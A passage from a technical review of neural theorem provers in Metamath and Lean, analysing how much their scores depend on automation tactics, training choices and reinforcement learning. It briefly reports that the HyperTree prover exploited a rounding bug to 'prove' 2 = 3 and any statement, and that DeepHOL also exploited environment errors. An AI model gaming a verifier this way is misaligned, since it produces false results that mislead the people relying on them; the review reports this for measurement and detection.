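| Results on the 244 test problems | GPT-f in Metamath | Tidy baseline in Lean | GPT-f in Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with one search | 1.3% | 18.0% | 24.6% |
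| Solved with eight searches | 1.6% | – | 29.2% |
| Average length of proofs found | 20.3 steps | 1.8 steps | 2.5 steps |

The tidy baseline solved 23 problems by trying each tactic once on the original goal. Expanding eight goals raised this to 44, but expanding up to 128 solved no more, so trying the same tactics for longer evidently doesn't substitute for choosing their arguments well.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-f did better in Lean mainly because it could learn to guide powerful tactics. Their example is a problem that asks for a proof that ab ≤ 1 when a² + b² = 2. GPT-f solved it in one line:

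```
nlinarith [sq_nonneg a, sq_nonneg b, sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

The third argument is the hint that (a − b)² cannot be negative, which `linarith` also needed in the earlier proof of 2ab ≤ a² + b². The tidy baseline failed on this problem because it calls `nlinarith` without extra facts. GPT-f in Metamath also failed, because it would have had to do the algebra in many small steps.

The tidy baseline supports this explanation more strongly than the example does. Zheng and colleagues report that GPT-f in Lean could solve every problem that either the tidy baseline or GPT-f in Metamath could. With eight searches, GPT-f's score is 27.6 points higher in Lean than in Metamath. The tidy baseline solved 18.0% of the problems, and problems that GPT-f also solved in Metamath make up at most 1.6 points of that. So at least 16.4 of the 27.6 points, or about 60% of the gap, come from problems that a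 fixed list of Lean tactics can solve without anything a model has learned.

By the same reasoning, automation alone could account for about three-fifths of GPT-f's score in Lean. The remaining 11 points come from problems that needed the model, probably in most cases together with the tactics, as in the example above.

### What else changed with the tactics

The 27.6 points can't all be attributed to automation, most obviously because the search budget also limited the result. Each expansion can add at most one step to a proof, so a search with 128 expansions can't find a proof of more than 128 steps. Zheng and colleagues say that even simple exercises can require hundreds of steps in Metamath, so some of the problems were out of reach however good the model was.

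Even within the limit, each extra step adds a chance of failure, so a larger budget might have helped the Metamath version much more than the Lean one.

The limit also leaves out any search that runs inside a call to `nlinarith`.

The training data also differed. The Lean version was also trained on data extracted from Lean's low-level proof terms, and the Metamath version on generated arithmetic. The two libraries contain different lemmas, and the model receives statements in different forms, since Metamath states explicitly facts such as "A is real" that Lean builds into its types. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, likewise advises readers to treat its table of proof assistants as a comparison of whole systems, not only of proof languages.

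The gap between Metamath and Lean also depends on the choice of problems. On theorems held out from each system's own library, GPT-f did about equally well in both, proving 42.6% in Metamath with the kind of search used here and 48.4% in Lean, a figure cited by Zheng and colleagues. The theorems and budgets differed, but this gap is far smaller than the one on the competition problems, where GPT-f proved 1.6% in Metamath and 29.2% in Lean. Library authors usually prove the lemmas a theorem needs shortly before the theorem itself, so a prover may need only a few steps even without automation. Competition problems come with no such preparation, and they also tend to suit Lean's arithmetic tactics. By contrast, the tidy baseline (without its four strongest tactics) proved only 10.5% of the Mathlib test theorems.

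*LAMP* (2026), which presents a newer Lean system, describes several later provers that specialise in Lean, such as the DeepSeek-Prover series. A brief search found no 2025 or 2026 study that tests one trained prover on the same problems in both Metamath and Lean, though one may exist.

### Learning during the search

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) gives better evidence about the effect of training, because it reports results before and after training in each environment. The method adapts ideas from AlphaZero to proofs, where a single step can leave several goals and the prover has to close them all.

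One part of the model, the *policy*, suggests tactics, and another, the *critic*, estimates the chance of proving each goal. The search values a tactic by multiplying the estimates for the goals it leaves. A tactic that leaves two goals with estimates of 0.9 and 0.5 has a value of 0.45, so it ranks below a tactic that leaves one goal with an estimate of 0.6. The search uses these values to select a partial proof, tries new tactics on all its open goals, and updates the values from those goals back to the original theorem. Over time, it relies less on the policy's suggestions and more on the values it has collected.

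In Metamath and Lean, the model first trains on mathematical papers and then learns to imitate human proofs. During the *online training* that follows, many copies of the prover search for proofs in parallel. When a search succeeds, the policy learns from the tactics in the proof. The critic also learns from failed searches, because they too show which goals the prover could and couldn't close. The copies load the updated model every few minutes, whereas expert iteration finishes a round of attempts before it retrains.

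Lample and colleagues also built a small environment called Equations for proving identities and inequalities between real-valued expressions. It has 219 elementary rules, such as A + B = B + A. At each step, the prover chooses a rule and, if necessary, the place to apply it. Proving that (x − y) − (x + y) + 2y = 0 takes 22 steps, whereas `ring` would prove it in one call. The model's starting data consists of random theorems that a program generated by applying the rules, with no human-written formal proofs. The evaluation uses 160 textbook-style identities, and the prover has to derive even cos²x + sin²x = 1.

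Equations does include a little automation. It closes goals that directly match a rule with no conditions, and it checks facts about specific rational numbers, such as 5 < (−3)². In an early version, the check also accepted approximate calculations, and the prover learned to exploit them. To "prove" that 2 = 3, it applied functions to both sides until it had to show that

e^(−e^(e²)) = e^(−e^(e³))

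Both numbers are so close to zero that the computer rounded them to 0 and accepted the equation. By exploiting this one automated check with similar tricks, the prover could prove any statement, which made its 100% score meaningless. The developers then restricted the check to exact calculations with rational numbers.

### Before and after online training

| Environment | Problems | Before | After |
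|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath | Held-out library theorems, 32 attempts each | 61.2% | 72.4% |
| Lean | miniF2F test problems, 64 attempts each | 35.3% | 41.0% |
| Equations | 160 identities, solved at least once | At most 36% | 91.3% |

The clearest result is in Metamath, where S(off, off) − U(off), the gain from training without automation, is 11.2 points. The test set has 1,000 theorems, and the prover never practised on them, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The 5.7-point gain in Lean is less certain because, with 244 problems, the standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points if the two results are independent.

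The Metamath theorems come from a library and the Lean problems from competitions, so these figures don't show that training helps more when automation is absent. Lample and colleagues didn't test their Metamath prover on miniF2F.

Online training gave the prover many attempts at each practice theorem, which could have raised some of the scores without any learning. To check this, Lample and colleagues gave a model without online training as many attempts at the Metamath validation theorems. Its score levelled off at 66%, while a model that kept learning passed 74% after seven days.

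Part of the gain came from judging goals better. In smaller runs, removing the critic lowered the score on the Metamath test theorems from 57.4% to 52.2% and on the identities from 78.1% to 65.6%. That fits the pattern in GPT-f, where learning to choose goals produced most of the improvement.

The gain is largest in Equations, which also gives the best evidence of discovered skill because the prover had neither strong tactics nor human proofs to imitate there. Without online training, the model stayed at or below 36% even after a similar number of attempts. However, the prover practised on the same 160 identities it was scored on. The result shows that it could find proofs far harder than its starting examples, but doesn't measure how well it would do on new identities.

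### Choosing which proofs to learn from

A successful search often finds several proofs of the same theorem, and the developers must decide which ones the model should learn from. Lample and colleagues compared five options in Metamath and Equations. The AlphaZero-style option trains the model on the tactics that the search favoured at every frequently visited goal, whether or not they led to a proof.

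| Training examples | Metamath validation | Metamath test | Equations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style | 51.6% | 54.4% | 37.5% |
| All proofs of the theorem | 57.4% | 54.8% | 37.5% |
| Shortest proof of the theorem | 68.6% | 57.4% | 71.3% |
| All proofs of every solved goal | 61.2% | 57.2% | 40.6% |
| Shortest proof of every solved goal | 65.0% | 58.8% | 78.1% |

Learning only from the shortest proofs nearly doubled the score in Equations, where early proofs could have many unnecessary steps. The prover's first proof that sin(2π + x) = sin x had 353 steps, and its best had 69. In Metamath, the gain was large on the validation theorems, whose statements the prover practised on. On the test theorems it was only 2 or 3 points, a gain that could be due to chance.

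In these two environments, a prover can shorten a proof only by finding a more direct argument or a more useful library theorem. In Lean, it can also replace ten basic steps with one call to `simp`. Lample and colleagues worried that the model would depend on automation tactics like `simp` and never learn the underlying arguments. For Lean, they therefore kept the proof that took the least computing time, since these tactics are usually slower than basic ones. They compared this with keeping the shallowest proof, the one with the shortest chain of steps.

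| Tactic | Frequency when keeping the shallowest proof | Frequency when keeping the fastest proof |
|---|---|---|
| `linarith` | 66 | 66 |
| `norm_num` | 58 | 55 |
| `ring` | 21 | 20 |
| `simp` | 62 | 38 |
| `rewrite` | 20 | 65 |
| `apply` | 11 | 35 |
| `exact` | 4 | 17 |

After three days, the prover that learned from fast proofs had solved 50.4% of the miniF2F validation problems, compared with 47.5% for the other prover. The difference is only seven problems, so it may be due to chance, but using `simp` less evidently didn't do much harm. The prover could probably replace some of its `simp` calls by naming lemmas itself. Its use of the arithmetic tactics hardly changed, either because it needed them or because they were fast enough to keep.

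## Language-model provers in Lean: how much of their proofs is automation

Most recent Lean provers are language models that write a whole proof as text, and they score far higher than GPT-f and HyperTree Proof Search did. *From Solvers to Research* reports that Kimina-Prover solved 80.7% of the miniF2F test problems in April 2025, with 8,192 attempts per problem, and that Seed-Prover solved 243 of the 244. These provers can call any Lean tactic, and their proofs often contain `nlinarith`, `simp` and `omega`. Finding out how many of the proofs depend on those calls is much harder.

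### The missing ablation

The most direct experiment would test or retrain one of these provers with `simp`, `omega`, `linarith`, `aesop` and `grind` disabled. A limited search found no such experiment on AlphaProof, DeepSeek-Prover, Kimina-Prover, Goedel-Prover, STP, Seed-Prover or any 2026 prover. The closest is a test of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on an obfuscated version of a Lean teaching game, covered in the next section.

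Fan and DeDeo barred their agent Meno only from the tactics that can use the axiom of choice, about 14% of the total. By their classification, `simp`, `ring`, `norm_num` and `omega` don't need the axiom, so Meno kept most of the automation relevant here.

A change of definitions can also take automation away from a trained prover. *TaoBench* states each theorem twice, once with definitions from Terence Tao's analysis textbook and once with Mathlib's. One theorem is backwards induction, which says that if a property holds for n, and always passes from m + 1 down to m, then it holds for every number up to n. Goedel-Prover-V2 proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts. It failed in all 128 attempts at the Tao version, where the file defines the natural numbers from scratch.

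`omega` works only with Lean's built-in number types, so it couldn't help in the second version. But the prover also lost Mathlib's lemmas about addition and order, and would have had to prove its own. The result doesn't separate the effects of these two losses, and it comes from a single theorem. On another theorem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 succeeded twice in 128 attempts with Tao's definitions and never with Mathlib's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

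### Automation in failed proofs

Without an ablation, much of the evidence comes from reading proofs. *FormalMATH* (Yu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested several provers on 5,560 Lean problems, from school olympiads to undergraduate mathematics. The best, Kimina-Prover, solved 16.46% with 32 attempts per problem. The paper reports that the provers often replace several steps of reasoning with a single call to a tactic such as `aesop` or `linarith`.

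They don't count these calls. Their figures come from 100 failed proofs by each of five provers. A general-purpose language model described and labelled the errors, and human experts corrected the labels. One proof could contain several kinds of error.

| Error | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, supervised | DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, after RL | Goedel-Prover | STP | Kimina-Prover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused automation tactics | 62% | 65% | 78% | 74% | 43% |
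| Incomplete proof | 77% | 62% | 86% | 44% | 93% |
| Failed on a complex inequality | 8% | 13% | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| Redundant hypotheses | 18% | 34% | 27% | 24% | 36% |

Misuse covers calls that run out of time, turn the goal into something harder, or don't suit the goal. In one example, the prover had to show that a function takes a particular form. It chose the value 0 without checking that 0 met the conditions, then called `simp` on what remained.

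The first two columns compare the same prover before and after reinforcement learning (RL). Misuse of automation differed by only 3 points, well within the standard error of about 7 points. RL evidently didn't correct this misuse, though the two samples contain different failures.

These percentages don't measure how much the provers depend on automation, because they leave out every successful proof. A prover could misuse `nlinarith` in most of its failed attempts and still use it well in every proof it completes.

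Differences in the provers' scores across subjects are another hint. With 32 attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover solved 17.47% of the high-school algebra problems, 33.71% of the precalculus problems and 5.21% of the calculus problems, but none in discrete mathematics or integration. Yu and colleagues attribute the differences to the training data. In a sample of 200 of Goedel-Prover's training problems, 68% were algebra or applied mathematics.

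Another possible cause is that Lean has arithmetic tactics that suit algebra but few comparable tactics for combinatorics or integrals. The precalculus score offers some support for this. Precalculus was one of the prover's better subjects, even though precalculus, number theory and discrete mathematics together made up less than 5% of the training sample, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation. The precalculus problems may, however, have been easier.

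### Frequent use and skilled use

Macbeth (2025), in *Proofs and the tools they use*, makes what looks like the opposite complaint. She rewrote Lean proofs from recent AI papers by hand and found that much of one proof was irrelevant because the model "does not understand the full strength of the automation", namely `linarith` and `simp`. She describes this as a common theme in her examples, but she has only a few, from systems she chose not to name, and she gives no counts.

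Both criticisms can be right, because a prover can use automation often but badly. It can call `linarith` on a goal that has no linear proof, and elsewhere spend ten lines deriving facts that `linarith` would have found by itself.

Macbeth's own versions show what skilled use looks like. A 1987 competition problem asks about integers x and y with y² + 3x²y² = 30x² + 517. Solving for y² gives

y² = 10 + 507 / (3x² + 1)

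The right side is at most 517, so y lies between −22 and 22. She states this bound in her proof and has Lean check the 45 possible values of y.

Another example is a 1983 olympiad problem about the sides a, b and c of a triangle. It asks for a proof that a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) is never negative. Macbeth's proof starts from a different expression:

(a + b − c)(c + a − b)(c − a)² + (b + c − a)(a + b − c)(a − b)² + (c + a − b)(b + c − a)(b − c)²

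Any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, so every factor is either positive or a square, and the expression can't be negative. It multiplies out to twice the expression in the problem. Finding this expression takes an idea, and a tactic can do the rest.

Macbeth had seen few generated proofs made up of a handful of steps that each call a powerful algorithm of known scope. She suggests that this is because some of the tactics are too new and because people rarely write proofs this way either. One tactic, `polyrith`, replaces itself with the calculation it finds, so finished proofs don't contain its name and a model can't learn to use it from them. A prover can therefore inherit a tactic without inheriting the skill to use it.

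*FormalMATH* contains one good example of skilled use of automation. A version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 had to show that no integers satisfy x³ + y⁴ = 7. The model itself chose to consider remainders after division by 13. A cube leaves 0, 1, 5, 8 or 12, and a fourth power leaves 0, 1, 3 or 9, so none of the 20 possible sums leaves 7. The model used `simp` to compute the remainders and `omega` to close the cases.

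In another attempt, the prover followed a written solution that used remainders after division by 7, and the proof failed. The plan was wrong, although Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to missing detail. If x and y are both multiples of 7, then x³ + y⁴ and 7 both leave remainder 0, so there is no contradiction for `omega` to find. A failed call to automation may therefore reflect an earlier mistake in the mathematics.

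A failed proof of the following inequality, for positive a, b and c, contains the opposite problem:

1/(a³ + b³ + abc) + 1/(b³ + c³ + abc) + 1/(c³ + a³ + abc) ≤ 1/(abc)

The prover tried to clear the denominators and called `nlinarith` with three facts about squares. The product of the three denominators has degree 9, and a polynomial of this kind can have 55 terms, far too many for the tactic to handle.

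The missing idea is the inequality a³ + b³ ≥ ab(a + b). It makes the first denominator at least ab(a + b + c), so the first fraction is at most c / (abc(a + b + c)). The other two fractions have matching bounds with numerators a and b, and the three bounds add up to 1/(abc). The solution that Yu and colleagues sketch bounds each fraction by 1/(abc), which only shows that the sum is at most 3/(abc). `nlinarith` could probably prove the missing inequality with a suitable hint, because a³ + b³ − ab(a + b) equals (a + b)(a − b)².

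The successful proof about x³ + y⁴ and the failed proof of the inequality both rely on automation, but only the prover that succeeded had split its problem into pieces the tactics could handle.

### Why counting calls misleads

Kim and Yun print a proof by one of their reinforcement-trained models that shows the difficulty with counts. The problem, from the 1960 olympiad, is to show that x < 45/8 if

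4x² / (1 − √(1 + 2x))² < 2x + 9

The proof calls `linarith` at least three times to establish that 1 + 2x is not negative, which is an assumption of the theorem that the prover could have cited directly. Two of the `nlinarith` calls do much more, using a fact the prover supplies, that the square of √(1 + 2x) is 1 + 2x. If s is the root, then 2x = s² − 1, the fraction simplifies to (s + 1)², and the assumed inequality becomes (s + 1)² < s² + 8. Therefore s < 7/2, which gives x < 45/8. A raw count gives these two calls the same weight as the calls that only restate an assumption.

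Many tactic calls may also be unnecessary. *ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to shorten Lean proofs. Applied repeatedly to 194 miniF2F proofs written by Goedel-Prover-V2, the model cut the average length from 334 tokens to 75. On 75 proofs from PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, it cut the average from 1,468 to 811. The average reduction per proof was 87% on miniF2F and 57% on PutnamBench.

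One of the PutnamBench proofs, which evaluates an integral equal to 22/7 − π, shrank from 1,097 tokens to 76. A line in the original proves a polynomial identity with `ring_nf`, then adds `<;> nlinarith` with several facts about squares. The symbol `<;>` runs the second tactic on every goal the first one leaves. `ring_nf` should prove the identity by itself, leaving no goals for `nlinarith` to run on, but a count of tactic names would still include `nlinarith`.

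A shortened proof isn't necessarily less automated. Gu and colleagues found that some shortened proofs ran much slower than the originals, usually because a brute-force check had replaced a longer but faster argument. Optimising for length made 114 of the 194 miniF2F proofs over 10% faster. Optimising for computing effort instead raised that number to 138, with slightly longer proofs.

The redundant steps don't seem to help a prover learn. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same model, one on Goedel-Prover-V2's proofs of a set of problems and the other on shortened versions of those proofs. The copy trained on the shortened proofs did about 2% better on miniF2F.

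A more informative count would include only the automation calls that have no short replacement. For each call in a finished proof, an experimenter could delete it or replace it with an assumption or a single library lemma, then recheck the proof in Lean. The call would count only if the proof failed every time. This test would take much less compute than retraining, but it would not show whether the prover could have found a longer proof from basic steps.

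### What automation can prove alone

A limited search found no score for automation alone in current Lean on miniF2F or PutnamBench. On miniF2F, the best available figure is still from the 2021 tidy baseline, which solved 44 problems (18.0%). Seed-Prover solved 199 more, so a fixed list of older tactics can't account for most of its score. Newer tactics such as `grind` might raise the baseline considerably.

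The way the problems are formalized also helps automation. Macbeth points out that when a competition problem asks for a number, the formal version often states the answer and requires only a proof. The formal version of one 1990 problem, for example, gives the solution as 13. A tactic can sometimes verify such an answer by calculation even if it could not have found it.

Hammers did very poorly on PutnamBench when it appeared. In *PutnamBench* (2024), the hammer for the proof assistant Isabelle solved three problems, all about magmas, which are sets with a single operation that need not obey any laws. Coq's hammer had up to two minutes per problem and solved none. All the methods tested, including language models, solved only six problems in total across the three proof assistants. The one problem solved in Lean and Coq needed a single crucial step, and `linarith` or `lia` did the rest.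 Automation alone therefore probably could not have solved the problems behind the 75 Goedel-Prover-V2 proofs in Gu and colleagues' later experiment, even allowing for the change of proof assistant.

Automation does much better on the smaller steps within a proof. To make training data, Gu and colleagues had a model turn written solutions into outlines of formal proofs, then made each step into a separate theorem, which gave them 518,000 theorems. They used an automation tactic to filter out the trivial ones, which left 307,000, and Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 145,000 of those.

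The filter thus removed about 211,000 theorems, or 41% of the total. If the tactic proved all of these, automation alone accounts for about 59% of the 356,000 steps that either method could prove. The breakdown into steps came from a written solution and a language model. The figures are consistent with a division of labour in which the model plans the proof and automation proves more than half of the steps.

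Automation also succeeds in some cases because the library already contains the needed result. *SorryDB* (2026) collects gaps that people left in real Lean projects, marked with the placeholder `sorry`, and includes a baseline that tries a fixed list of tactics on each gap. `grind`, `aesop` and `exact?` filled the most gaps. `exact?` filled the most that no other tactic could, mainly in teaching projects, where a single Mathlib lemma often solves the exercise. `grind` succeeded on a wider range of projects.

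Automation does best when someone has chosen the lemmas for it. Given the premises of the human proofs, the tools in *Hammering with Vampire in Lean* together solved 64% of 196,083 theorems. Without premises, `aesop` solved about 5% of Mendoza-Smith's sample. The theorems and tools differ, but the gap suggests that a prover could do well on library theorems by learning little more than which lemmas to name. DeepHOL Zero largely did this in HOL Light.

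### Testing whether the model's choices matter

ReProver learned from human proofs without reinforcement learning, and Mendoza-Smith's experiment with it shows how to test a model's choices without disabling automation. The totals given earlier include both classical theorems, whose library proofs depend on the axiom of choice, and constructive theorems, whose proofs do not.

| | `aesop` alone | ReProver's tactic, then `aesop` | Tactic meant for another theorem, then `aesop` |
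|---|---|---|---|
| 50 constructive theorems | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| 201 classical theorems | 3 | 9 | 0 |

On the classical theorems, ReProver's suggestions for the theorem being proved led to nine proofs, and suggestions for other theorems led to none. If the two were equally useful, a split that uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. On the constructive theorems, where `aesop` was already fairly successful, ReProver added only one proof. A model's apparent contribution therefore depends on how many of the theorems automation can already prove without it.

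For about three-quarters of the theorems in each group, Lean accepted at least one of ReProver's eight suggestions as a first step, so most of its failures weren't due to invalid tactics. Finding a step that left a goal `aesop` could prove was harder.

The same control would work for a reinforcement-trained prover. An experimenter could swap the `nlinarith` hints in its successful proofs between suitable theorems and count how many proofs still pass. Doing this before and after reinforcement learning would show whether training had improved the prover's choice of hints or only made it call the tactic more often.

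A January 2026 preprint tested the choice of tactics differently, by giving DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 fixed *tactic skeletons*, outlines of common proof patterns for the model to complete. With 16 attempts per miniF2F problem, the model's score rose from 15.2% to 21.7%. If the gain is real, the trained prover was underusing patterns that a person could write down in advance. But this prover's reported score with 32 attempts is 50.0%, so the starting score of 15.2% suggests a very restrictive setup, and the skeletons may have partly made up for those restrictions.

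### New proofs or more likely ones

Reinforcement learning might enable a prover to find proofs that it could not find before, or it might make proofs that the prover already found occasionally more likely. Repeated sampling helps to tell these apart. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose training raises a model's chance of proving some theorem in a single attempt from 0.5% to 2%. With 32 attempts, the chance of finding a proof rises from 15% to 48%. With 3,200 attempts, the trained and untrained models are both almost certain to succeed, so training gives almost no advantage. If the untrained model can't produce the proof at all, the advantage remains however many attempts both models get.

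Two sets of results compare DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 before and after its reinforcement learning. *Leanabell-Prover* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists scores for miniF2F, and Yu and colleagues used FormalMATH-Lite, a set of 425 problems from their benchmark.

| Attempts per problem | miniF2F, before | miniF2F, after | FormalMATH-Lite, before | FormalMATH-Lite, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 48.2% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 48.0% |
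| 128 | 50.4% | 51.6% | 42.1% | 48.8% |
| 3,200 | 53.3% | 54.9% | 46.8% | 50.4% |

On FormalMATH-Lite, the gap shrinks from 7.6 points to 3.5, so at least part of the gain came from making existing proofs more likely. The remaining gap is hard to interpret because Yu and colleagues used the reinforcement-trained model to choose the problems, taking about equal numbers that it could and could not solve within a limited number of attempts. This favours it over the earlier version, since it had already solved about half the set. On the full benchmark, the reinforcement-trained model led by only 1.2 points with 32 attempts, or about 67 of the 5,560 problems.

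Changing the prompt closed most of the remaining gap. When the models reasoned in words before writing a proof, the earlier version solved 50.6% of FormalMATH-Lite with 3,200 attempts and the reinforcement-trained version solved 51.7%. The reasoning prompt thus helped the earlier version about as much as reinforcement learning had. A model may therefore be able to solve a problem even if it has failed 3,200 times with another prompt.

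The miniF2F gap hardly narrows, but at 3,200 attempts it is only about four problems. With few attempts, reinforcement learning helped about as much as making four times as many attempts, since the earlier version with 128 attempts did slightly better than the later one with 32.

Zhang and colleagues also trained their own version of the prover. For reinforcement learning, they used only statements that the model had proved in 2 to 16 of 32 attempts, so it could already prove every theorem it trained on, though it might still have learned something useful for other problems. Its miniF2F score rose from 54.9% to 56.6% with 32 attempts and from 56.7% to 59.0% with 128. The gain didn't shrink with more attempts, as it would have if training had only made existing proofs more likely, but these differences also amount to only a few problems.

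Expert iteration seems to have achieved more. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's base model, before supervised training on proofs, solved 42.2% of miniF2F with 6,400 attempts per problem. Goedel-Prover, which started from the same base model, solved 57.6% with only 32 attempts per problem. However, Goedel-Prover also had a large set of example proofs to learn from, which may account for some of the improvement.

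STP, which generates conjectures and learns from its proofs of them, gives similar evidence. With 3,200 attempts per problem, it solved about 226 of the FormalMATH-Lite problems, compared with 199 for the supervised version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5. It therefore solved at least 27 problems that the supervised version missed. Adding all the successes of Goedel-Prover and both versions of DeepSeek-Prover raised STP's total only to about 230, so STP apparently extended what the others could do instead of solving a different set of problems. Some of the additional proofs may depend on new ways to prepare a goal for `nlinarith`, and a count of solved problems can't distinguish these from proofs that don't need `nlinarith`.

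Gu and colleagues' work on shortening proofs shows more clearly how reinforcement learning can narrow the variety of a model's attempts while making each one more reliable. After two rounds of expert iteration, their model shortened miniF2F proofs by an average of 45.1% with one attempt and 70.6% with the best of 32. Reinforcement learning raised the first figure to 63.6% but left the second almost unchanged, at 70.9%. On PutnamBench proofs, it raised the one-attempt figure from 6.9% to 14.9% but lowered the best-of-32 figure from 24.7% to 21.1%. Shortening a proof is a different task from finding one, so a prover might not behave the same way.

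A specific proof technique that appears only after reinforcement learning would be better evidence of discovery than a few extra solved problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 reports one candidate, an unexpected use of library lemmas. People wrote the lemmas, so the discovery would lie in recognising where they help. To test whether this use was new, an experimenter could sample the model from before reinforcement learning many times, under several prompts, and look for the same lemmas in its attempts. The experimenter could also recheck the proofs in a current version of Lean and list their axioms, because an odd choice of lemmas could be a sign that the prover is exploiting an error in its environment, as DeepHOL and HyperTree Proof Search both learned to do.

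## Lean with only basic tactics: the obfuscated Natural Number Game and Nazrin

Two studies come closer to taking automation away from provers in Lean. In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) gave DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and four other language models 68 problems that people normally solve by rewriting and induction. Li restricted the models only after they had finished training. In *Nazrin*, Aniva, Oikawa and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network that chooses only elementary steps. This restriction applied from the start of training, but the network learned from existing library proofs.

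### A game with its own numbers

Li's problems come from the Natural Number Game, which Kevin Buzzard and Jon Eugster made to teach Lean. The game defines its own natural numbers from zero and a successor function, where `succ n` is the number after n. Two rules define addition:

a + 0 = a

a + succ b = succ (a + b)

Players prove everything else from a few such rules, a version of the Peano axioms. In the level *add_comm (level boss)* (2024), for example, they use results from earlier levels to prove that x + y = y + x.

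Most of Lean's arithmetic automation doesn't work on the game's numbers, because they are a separate type. `omega` handles only built-in numbers, and `ring` and `linarith` need a registered proof that the type obeys the usual laws of algebra. `simp` can also behave differently in the game. Peter B (2022) reported in *Natural Numbers Game* that a proof with a `simp` step worked in an older version of the game but failed in ordinary Lean.

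The game's developers also weakened `simp`. In a 2020 thread in the Lean community's chat archive, a Lean developer noticed that many of the game's lemmas had no `simp` tag, so in one multiplication level `simp` couldn't use the rule that a × 0 = 0. *make simp_add available in the entire game #54* (Eugster, 2024) includes code that removes another tag, so `simp` can do nothing until the game unlocks it.

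Without automation, even small facts take several steps. In *NNG4 in vscode*, Cavazos (2025) posted a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 that uses eight tactic calls. The calls unfold 2 and 1 into successors, apply the rules for addition, and fold the result back into 4. According to a draft level for the game, *Twenty add twenty is forty* (2023), `decide` can prove the same fact in one call.

The game does teach some automation, however. The level *making life simple* (2025) introduces `simp`. The next level, *the simplest approach* (2024), adds `simp_add`, which calls `simp only` with three lemmas about addition and proves goals that only require rearranging a sum. The 68 problems include the part of the game that contains these two levels, although Li presents the game as a test without `simp` or `linarith`.

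### Scrambling the names

Li wanted to know whether models work out a proof from the definitions or rely on familiar names such as `add_comm`. To test this, Li scrambled the name of every definition, operator, axiom and theorem. At noise level λ, each character has this chance of being swapped for a random one:

P = λ^2.5

The program also inserts characters with probability 0.4P and deletes them with probability 0.3P. Li used six noise levels, from 0 (the original game) to 1 (completely random names). At level 0.2, P is about 1.8%, so an eight-character name such as `succ_add` has an 87% chance of having no characters substituted. That chance falls to 43% at level 0.4 and 7% at level 0.6.

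Each prompt contained the scrambled definitions, the theorem to prove, all the earlier theorems and a list of available tactics. The model replied with a plan in words and a Lean proof, and could not use Lean's errors to correct the proof. Li tested each model five times per theorem at every noise level, for 2,040 attempts per model.

For each model, Li used an analysis of variance to test whether the average scores at the six levels differ by more than the variation between runs would explain. The table gives the p-values. A low p-value means that differences this large would be unlikely if scrambling had no effect.

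| Model | Li's category | p-value, accuracy | p-value, response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Specialised prover | 0.31 | Below 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 0.16 | Below 0.001 |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 0.09 | Below 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.02 | Below 0.001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | General | 0.0001 | Below 0.001 |

All five models slowed down when the names changed, but only GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became significantly less accurate. Li concludes that the reasoning models and DeepSeek-Prover-V2 can work from logical structure alone, while the general models depend partly on familiar names.

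The evidence for this division is weaker than it may look in the table. GPT-5's and GPT-4o's results are fairly close, although they fall on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 threshold. With five models tested, a threshold of 0.01 would be a reasonable guard against false positives, and only Claude Sonnet 4.5's result would meet it.

A non-significant result also does not mean that accuracy stayed the same. Each model made 340 attempts per noise level. If it succeeded in about half of them, the standard error of the difference between two levels could be as large as 3.8 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a drop of 5 points. The test also ignores the order of the noise levels, so it is less sensitive to a gradual decline than a trend test would be.

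A small drop in accuracy is also weak evidence of skill if the prover solved almost nothing with the original names, because it had little accuracy to lose. A prover that solved most of the problems under every naming would have shown real skill with the game's rules. Li plots the success rates but does not list them in the text.

The slowdown is harder to interpret than the accuracy. Li suggests that the models had to search more or reconstruct the meaning of the unfamiliar terms. But random strings of unusual characters usually take more tokens than ordinary words, so a model could need longer to write the same proof. The measured time also includes any delay at the provider, since it runs from sending the query to receiving the reply.

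### Arithmetic under other names

Scrambling leaves the structure of arithmetic intact. Here is a proof that a + b = b + a in the style of the game, followed by the same proof with made-up scrambled names:

```
induction b with d hd
· rw [add_zero, zero_add]; rfl
· rw [add_succ, succ_add, hd]; rfl

induction b with d hd
· rw [kø3, wz_p]; rfl
· rw [r9m, tt4a, hd]; rfl
```

The tactics are the same, and only the four lemma names differ. A model that has memorized the original proof can take the new names from the prompt, which gives the statement of every earlier theorem. Solutions to this popular teaching game are probably common in training data, so a model could keep its accuracy through inherited skill, by reproducing the pattern of a human proof.

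Li acknowledges this limitation but reports that the models' output contained no attempts to translate the scrambled terms back and no mention of Peano arithmetic. This is weak evidence because output can follow a remembered pattern without naming its source. Li proposes a stricter test with entirely new axioms.

The bigger problem for the question of automation is that Li varied the names but not the tactics. The result for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 is roughly an S(on, off) score, since the prover trained with Lean's automation and was tested mostly without it. The experiment has no S(on, on) score on the same problems, so we can't tell how much losing automation lowered the score. It also has no score for the model before reinforcement learning, so any skill with basic tactics could have come from pretraining or human proofs.

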